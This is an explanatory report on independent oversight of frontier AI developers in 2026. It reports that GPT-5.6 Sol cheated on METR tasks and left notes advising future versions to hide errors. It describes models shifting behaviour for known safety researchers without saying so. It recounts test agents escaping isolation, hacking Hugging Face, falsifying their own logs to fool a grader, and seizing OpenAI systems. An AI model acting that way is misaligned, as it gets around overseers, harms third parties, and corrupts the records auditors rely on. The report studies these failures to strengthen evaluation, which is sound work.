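In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under much tighter restrictions. OpenAI provided the final model, a version it called "railfree", the raw chain of thought and updated answers to the questionnaire from the spring. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to review and approve the text.

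METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the evaluation only for confidential material, and METR reports that this review didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on unpublished information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

The warning is fair because readers cannot see the reports that a company would have blocked. A reassuring report that needed the company's approval is therefore weaker evidence than the same report from an evaluator who was free to publish an unfavorable one. METR's good faith doesn't remove this problem, since OpenAI could block publication.

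The terms still varied considerably between projects, as later reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review.

| METR publication in 2026 | Company's power over the text | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
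| Frontier Risk Report, May | Silent exit; redaction of its own unpublished information | Only the redactions METR judged highly relevant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June | Review and approval before publication | The review changed no conclusions |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Veto; redaction of any part | Anthropic redacted nothing; METR made minor edits after its feedback |
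| Review of Anthropic's automated R&D section, November | Redaction of unpublished information | The redactions that were important to its conclusions |

For the November review, METR also had an explicit right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers can then give less weight to conclusions that rely on evidence they cannot see.

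### Three answers from one test

METR was also unable to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated too often, a problem that better publication terms would not have solved. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software.

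The estimate depends on how METR counts the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

How METR counts cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if METR counts cheating as failure, 80% if it counts cheating as success, and 60% (three out of five) if it discards the cheating attempts. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's horizon by the first method and within it by the other two.

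None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the interval for that method runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

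METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion may well be right, but those other scores came from OpenAI, the company under assessment.

METR was also somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly overt and that OpenAI detected and reported the incidents, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse. This inference holds only if worse behaviour would be about as easy to spot. METR recognised this problem and wrote that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result could mean that a model is safer or that it is better at hiding misbehaviour, and METR thinks that telling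 these apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

Similar problems arose with models after GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Models that adapt to who is asking

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. A model that can recognise a test could behave better during it, or deliberately underperform if the test measures dangerous skills. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce published a study of a closely related ability, a model's recognition of the person it is talking to.

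Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude models the same questions under 280 different user identities. There were 70 famous people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 invented members of the American public. The models learned who the user was from an email address, a folder name and a short memory file in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. None of the questions had anything to do with the user's identity. The models had to:

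- choose an action in an ethical dilemma and say how confident they were that they would really take it
- estimate their chance of solving a very hard problem
- grade another answer out of ten
- respond to requests that were borderline harmful

Each identity got about 100 questions per task. On average, the effect of being famous in AI was small but highly significant (p < 0.001). Compared with answers to ordinary users, answers to famous AI people were 1.4 percentage points less confident on the dilemmas and 1.5 points less confident on the hard problems. Grades fell by 0.11 points out of ten. The model also reasoned before answering 4 points more often on the dilemmas and 10 points more often on the borderline requests. Unknown people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so the employer explains part of the effect, and recognition of the name adds to it.

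A few people produced much larger shifts. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence about the dilemmas fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. The model was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. For Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of the AI industry, the model's suspicion rose by 14 points. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall effect, compared with about one expected by chance. The study found no sign that any of these people had sought special treatment.

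The researchers then tested Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered stated confidence in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. When they ran all 280 identities on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, safety researchers again took eight of the top ten places, but Askell came 45th.

Newer models rarely mention the user's identity in their reasoning. In the 24-model comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of its reasoning records, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, even though the behavioural shifts persisted. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63%, was the main exception among recent models. The researchers could read only summaries of the Claude Sonnet models' reasoning, and these summaries may have left out some mentions.

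These results probably overstate how much identity matters in a typical test. The researchers chose tasks and Claude models that had shown an effect in a pilot, and dropped several tasks that had not. They also measured mostly the models' self-reports, and a model that reports less confidence isn't necessarily less able or less safe.

### What a test result is still worth

A shift of one or two points would not overturn METR's conclusions about rogue deployments. It matters more that models can treat a known safety researcher differently without writing anything that reveals it. Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR lists among its technical staff, had one of the two largest overall effects in the main study. An evaluator who tests a model from a personal account may therefore not see the behaviour that an ordinary customer would.

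Success on a test is more trustworthy than failure. A model that honestly completes a dangerous task has the ability, whatever it believed about the situation, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may be holding back. In 2025 METR tried to determine whether GPT-5 was holding back by having another AI review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped establish that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. This method becomes less useful if newer models adapt their behaviour without mentioning it in their reasoning.

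Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, would rely less on artificial tests. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote its study, objected that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. His objection is strongest for rare and severe harms, which auditors need to anticipate. But real use can show whether a model's good behaviour in tests carries over to ordinary work. METR's May report similarly gave more weight to incidents than to benchmarks of how models tend to behave.

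Evaluators could also make their tests less exposed by running each one under several identities, as Transluce did, and treating any difference as a warning. Clearer questions may help too. Zhong and colleagues tried four detailed marking guides, and three closed the gap in grading. The tasks they dropped after the pilot mostly had fairly objective answers. But objective scoring does not protect against cheating, as METR had already found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

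### The repeat planned for late 2026

METR tentatively planned to run a similar exercise with AI companies in late 2026. It appears not to have published a second Frontier Risk Report by 5 December. Its home page that day featured other work, including its investigation of the Hugging Face incident and an assessment of Anthropic alone.

The Anthropic assessment, published on 5 November, is narrower in subject but draws on more data. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and METR also interviewed its staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that "we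 redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

A study of one company cannot show whether the other three have also sped up, or whether rogue deployments have become harder to stop since March, as METR predicted. The second exercise may already be under way. If its window closed at the end of November and the write-up took as long as the first, the report would appear in early February 2027.

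## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and disclosed it the next day.

OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the agents' records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators saw far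 more raw evidence than most outside evaluators do, but it was far too much for three people to read.

### The terms of the investigation

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on 29 July to a two-day visit. OpenAI invited the team back twice, and by 16 August they had spent six days on site. The researchers could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express. As usual for METR, they took no payment but had free use of OpenAI's models, and they used about $400,000 worth to analyse the records.

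The agreement covered seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI meant to release them
- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, in order
- how they reasoned, and how their reasoning changed
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether separate copies of the models collaborated
- whether the design of the test contributed

OpenAI requested the last question and set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. There was a reason to end on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, but that date excluded the following week, when agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems.

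Several topics were outside the agreement, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The team could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Its account therefore describes the agents in detail but hardly assesses OpenAI.

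OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained the main model.

The report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. This is useful because the investigators could have worded the statement differently if OpenAI had removed something important. As in METR's May report, the investigators themselves judged what was important. The statement also doesn't cover the changes they made in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone.

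### Thirty years of reading

The team had two main sets of records. One was a copy of about 1.2 million message board entries, mostly fragments of files that agents had split up to share. Wijk and colleagues identified about 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files in these entries. The other was about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought. The team also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

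If each transcript contained a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), reading them all would take one person more than 30 years:

- 1,300 transcripts × 1 million tokens = 1.3 billion tokens
- at 0.75 words per token, about 975 million words
- at 250 words a minute, 65,000 hours
- at 2,000 working hours a year, about 32 years

This is probably an underestimate, because many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team stayed in the offices until 10 each night. Three people reading for 14 hours a day would have finished about five transcripts in six days. The messages were shorter, but reading them at 20 seconds each would still have taken one person about nine weeks. They were also hard to understand out of context, partly because the agents had developed their own jargon.

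AI models therefore did most of the reading. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised the team's usage limit to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to process 1.3 billion tokens in just over three minutes. The investigators searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or evading security checks. In each search, the model listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. The investigators then read some of these passages, along with summaries written by other AI agents.

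A person can still check a claim that something happened by reading the passage that supports it, but a claim that something never happened depends on how thorough the search was. For example, one search looked for agents that tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack. It returned ten results. Between three and six were real cases of an agent considering a warning, and none of those agents sent one. A person could read all ten results in an afternoon, but could not rule out that the search had missed a case without reading everything else.

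### What a sample of 100 messages can show

The investigators needed to know whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from those posted on the board between 7 and 13 July, leaving out shared files, and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that wrote each message. The agents found the exact action for 93 messages, the probable author but not the action for six, and no author for one.

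If the six probable matches are right, only 1% of the sampled messages came from agents missing from the dataset. The 95% confidence interval for the dataset's coverage runs from just under 95% to almost 100%. Wijk and colleagues put the coverage at "well over 95%", which is a fair best guess but a little more confident than the sample alone justifies. They estimated that the dataset held a smaller share of the agents' actual activity on the board, slightly over 90%, because many transcripts had gaps or ended early. The 93 exact matches are consistent with a share anywhere from 86% to 97%.

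Sampling suits records that are too large to read in full, because its precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the archive. A sample of 100 messages would have been almost as informative if the board had held 63 million. But a small sample can easily miss rare things. If one message in a thousand came from a group of agents missing from the dataset, there would be about 63 such messages, and a sample of 100 would have a 90% chance of missing them all. The sample also could not reveal agents that never used the board. Some agents did communicate elsewhere, though the investigators think this was a small minority of the traffic.

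Sampling had already proved useful on the investigators' second visit, when they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They sampled 100 messages, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. It then tested about 300 messages concerning the attack and traced a quarter of them, which suggested that the investigators had seen only about 30% of the relevant activity.

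OpenAI responded with 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This time it used a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the board, so the selection no longer depended on which parts of the attack the company already knew about. The second search for the 15 messages showed that the first had missed half of those that could be traced, so failing to find a message's author doesn't prove that the author's transcript is missing.

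### Records the agents had altered

Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. They had found a way to make the log show one action while the computer performed another. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed one word appeared to print another.

The agents' reasoning shows that they wanted to fool an automated marker, which they wrongly thought would check their transcripts for cheating. The searches found little evidence that they tried to fool people, but a transcript that could fool a marker could also mislead an auditor. Anyone who traces a conclusion back to a transcript normally assumes that the transcript is accurate. If the agent can change the transcript, the auditor needs a separate record to compare it with, such as a log that the agent cannot access. The investigators could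 ask OpenAI for more data but had no direct access to its systems.

Each affected transcript contained only a few altered entries, so the 7% figure does not mean that 7% of the evidence was false. The figure is also a minimum, because the search that produced it missed several cases that the team found in other ways, and skilful tampering would be harder to detect than clumsy tampering. Wijk and colleagues argue that they would have expected to see intermediate attempts too if any agent had falsified its record on a large scale. This argument is reasonable for the week they studied but weaker for the message board, because OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control that they could feasibly have deleted or edited messages.

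The agents' chain of thought appears to have remained a useful safeguard. The investigators searched for agents that disguised it to fool the marker and found none. Agents often openly described their plans to tamper with the log, which gave the investigators another way to detect the tampering. This safeguard may not last, and in October METR called for companies to treat the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

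The team found the altered entries only on its third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the team would have relied on these transcripts in its report without warning readers that some were partly false.

### An AI analyst involved in the incident

The investigators did most of their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved in the incident. They estimated that about 5% of the agents involved were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and that nearly all the rest were copies of an unreleased research model.

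Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes were ordinary. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, so checking their work required a lot of reading. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

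More seriously, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to accept the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Wijk described it to The Indian Express as "very credulous". In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI-written summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

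Random errors tend to cancel out over many transcripts, but a bias towards charitable readings does not, and it affects some findings more than others. It would have little effect on the number of agents on the board, which came mainly from a text search for the board's address. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people deserves less confidence because it depends on a model recognising deception. The investigators say their searches could have missed stronger examples.

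The team also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. During the incident, copies of it had cooperated with other agents in activity that they knew OpenAI did not want, and reading about that cooperation might have made the analysis agents more likely to do the same. The team noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have detected them. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but Mother Jones reports that he expects it to become a realistic concern in future investigations.

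An auditor can reduce this dependence by testing the AI analyst on questions with known answers. The investigators did this for the timing of events. The transcripts gave approximate times only for the start and end of each agent's run, so the team estimated the time of each action from clues in the text. It then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were correct to within a few minutes. A similar test for deception would involve hiding known examples in the transcripts and counting how many the model reports. If it found 18 of 20, its failure to find deception elsewhere would be some evidence that there was none, at least of the same kind. Repeating the analysis with another developer's model would also help, though OpenAI might object to sending its transcripts to a competitor.

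### Scope, control and access

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure is more relevant to judging how serious the incident was and whether the company is fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, disputed that trade secrets prevent proper inspection. She said nuclear and aviation companies also have intellectual property, yet outsiders can still get access to their systems.

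OpenAI also controlled much of the process. It chose the dates, supplied the data and computing resources, and could decline to invite the same investigators back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge the pressure this created. They knew that a report could discourage other companies from letting outsiders investigate serious incidents, and they say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but some close decisions about wording may have favored OpenAI.

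The investigators credit OpenAI with bringing them in while its own inquiry was still running and giving them more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted. They saw no sign of redaction. After the first visit, the team had too little data to draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back to fill the gaps when it could have stopped there. Cotra says their understanding of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. The investigators call the exercise an excellent precedent.

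The investigators had enough access to challenge an early account of why the agents attacked. In July, The Decoder reported OpenAI's account that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test solutions. The investigators found that, days before the attack, agents on the board had already worked out how to generate the answers. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was marked so they could make their cheating look legitimate.

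The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. The team had an AI model tag the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It tagged 97 as interested in the marking system, which it labelled the main motive for about 60, and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Nobody had time to check the tags carefully. If the finding is right, hiding the answers better would not stop agents that already have them, so developers would also need to protect the marking system and the logs.

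This supports the investigators' defence on the seven questions. It does not answer Shlegeris's objection, because even perfect evidence about the agents' behaviour in one week could not show whether OpenAI can now contain them. The company was free to set these limits because no law required it to let in outside investigators. U.S. Representative Suhas Subramanyam has complained that even reporting such incidents is voluntary and wants Congress to make it mandatory.

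### What OpenAI said about itself

On the day the investigators published their findings, OpenAI released its own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It is less than half as long as theirs but covers much of what they could not, from the agents' first messages in May to the company's repairs. The investigators did not see it before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking it.

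The company's account includes several missed warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May (approximately) | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to use the board in June |
| 27 June | An alert that led to agents using an improvised message board during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
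| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service | Staff rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked its agents to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response, and that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board. These admissions are the strongest public evidence about the company's own conduct. They are fairly credible because OpenAI had little reason to invent them, but outsiders cannot tell whether it left out anything worse.

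OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, and that such behaviour had become more common as training went on. The test added to the problem by including 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These were 22% of the test's tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. The investigators agreed with OpenAI that impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating, though the explanation also depends on OpenAI's decision to run tens of thousands of agents at once, some of them for days.

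The report's reassurances have less support. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company expanded that system after studying this incident, so catching the same incident is an easy test. The August investigation did not cover this claim, although METR and Redwood staff later tested OpenAI's monitoring.

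The two reports also seem to disagree about the altered records. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use, while Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different log. Someone with access to both logs needs to compare them, because OpenAI's plan to prevent another incident relies heavily on monitoring what agents write and do.

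In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. The outside investigators only summarised it, reporting that the instructions told agents to use one specific software weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. Without the full text, readers cannot judge how clearly OpenAI told the agents what was off limits. OpenAI also says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI and assisting its lawyers.

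### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

On 28 July, a day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. They would try to establish what drove the behaviour, how it arose in training, and whether the company's planned fix would address the cause.

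Transcripts alone rarely settle those questions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating suspicious AI behaviour, argues that a bad action does not prove that a model has bad aims, because there may have been a harmless reason for the action. Researchers who have looked closely at alarming behaviour in the past have mostly found benign explanations. To test such an explanation, an investigator needs to rerun the model with something changed. Here, the investigator might give the agents only solvable tasks, or tell them plainly that nobody would check how they got their answers.

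| What METR proposed, as The Decoder describes it | What the August investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | Transcripts covering slightly over 90% of board activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
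| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because training was outside the agreement |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR also suggested that narrower investigations could establish basic facts more quickly, and the August report fits that description. Six of its seven questions closely match ones in the proposal. The report omits the proposal's questions about causes and remedies, so the public has only OpenAI's answers to those.

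The investigators' lack of access to the model is the hardest gap to fill. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a sensible precaution with a model that had helped break into another company, but it prevents anyone from repeating the behaviour under controlled conditions. OpenAI kept the model in restricted storage, so outside researchers could still study it in a secure, disconnected environment if the company agreed or a court or regulator ordered it to allow this. METR's most demanding suggestion is to retrain a model without certain parts of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This could provide much stronger evidence of the cause than reading transcripts, but outside researchers would need the developer's data and a great deal of computing power.

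## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent six days in OpenAI's offices and returned only when OpenAI invited them. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host outside assessors for longer. These embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months, with access close to an employee's. By December a team from METR was working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed four narrower agreements.

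### From an essay to signed agreements

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first promise on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that developers should improve their models more slowly, partly because AI had started to speed up its own development and partly because of the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders have no reason to believe that a company is slowing down unless somebody checks, so the first step of his plan would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to each frontier developer. The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for its competitors.

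Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he said OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay in three words but did not announce a policy.

On 18 September Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) assigns the work to Faculty, Accenture's AI business, which will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that there was no settled way to fund them.

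Eleven days later President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Each company promises four layers of checking:

- controls that monitor its models during training and use
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
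- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes any problems

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no testing method. The accord's text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until that happens, the reports go to the company's own directors, who are not an outside forum in Bovens's sense.

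The terms were harder to agree on. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control by the company. Yet as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over publication, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic's position seems to have softened within days. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had started working inside the company, on terms that gave it no veto.

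OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the work supports its commitments under the White House accord. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, noticed that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge of employee-level access, which was a much stronger commitment than the accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation on frontier AI.

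### What a test of the finished model misses

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Most outside evaluators get the last one, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wants outsiders to carry out "training-run assessments" as well. They would examine the intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in training, the record of what the model did, and how the developer reacted to warning signs. Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend.

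If a model starts hiding its mistakes halfway through training and the developer penalises the hiding it catches, the model may learn either to stop hiding them or to hide them better. It could pass the final test in either case. The training record might show which happened, because it would include the kinds of hiding the developer caught and how the model's reasoning changed afterwards.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI published the finding itself. An evaluator with access only to the finished model would have had little chance of discovering the behaviour.

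The problem is worse when a model can recognise a test, which Apollo Research (2026) gives as a reason for evaluators to see more than the model's answers. One remedy is to show them records of how staff use the model internally, since it has less reason to think that ordinary work is a test.

Some risks come from a company's own conduct, which tests of its models cannot reveal. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes Amodei as writing that embedded evaluators could check at the level of "nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. In June, for example, OpenAI's staff decided that an alert about agents using a message board was no reason to stop a hacking test. Outsiders learned of that decision when OpenAI disclosed it two months later. An evaluator with an employee's access could have asked about it that week, though there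 is no guarantee that anyone would have seen its importance.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

On the day Anthropic announced its choice of Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter on how to make such arrangements credible. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for at least the following:

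1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. No frontier AI company owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
2. Each company takes in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings and access. They can speak to the board promptly and without a filter, and publish their evidence after a time-limited redaction process. The company may redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
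4. The company does not retaliate over unflattering findings, for instance by suing, and evaluators can count on their funding even after bad news.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including the systems and offices that senior risk assessors use and candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Data belonging to customers and other third parties is an exception.

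Several signatories run organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they would gain from more demand for embedded evaluators. But the conditions would also restrict their business, so the letter does more than promote their services. A bigger weakness is the exception for intellectual property in the third condition, because companies and evaluators disagree most about what counts as a trade secret.

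The letter calls for conditions like these to be standardised and enforced, and gives the AEF-1 standard's terms as an example. It cites early adoption by Transluce in a mental health evaluation, by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio in its working principles, and by METR in its May report on four companies. Adopters can evidently still make compromises, since any company in METR's pilot could have left without the public knowing.

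### How the agreements compare

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. The third tier combines similar publishing rights with employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator known to have it.

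METR's team uses Anthropic's computers and offices. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, staff may treat the visitors much like colleagues who work on alignment risk, and Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, and must send any follow-up about confidential information through the company.

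| | What the letter asks for | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to highly privileged employees | Close to Anthropic's risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Announced as comparable to an employee's; more limited than METR's in October | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Payment | Nothing that depends on findings | METR uses its own donations | Anthropic pays directly | Unclear |
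| Other ties | No other significant business | No AI company funding; critics cite links to Anthropic's investors and staff | Sells services built on Claude | Earlier joint research |
| Redaction | Narrow grounds and a time limit | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may object publicly | Unsettled in September | Confidential material, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
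| Freedom to publish | Full editorial control | No company veto | Anthropic reserves approval of new evaluators' reports | Own conclusions, with limits on using what staff say |
| Contact with staff | Candid one-to-one conversations | Staff encouraged to share information | Direct conversations planned | Staff chosen by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names |
| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Board committee receives reports under the accord | Same | Same |

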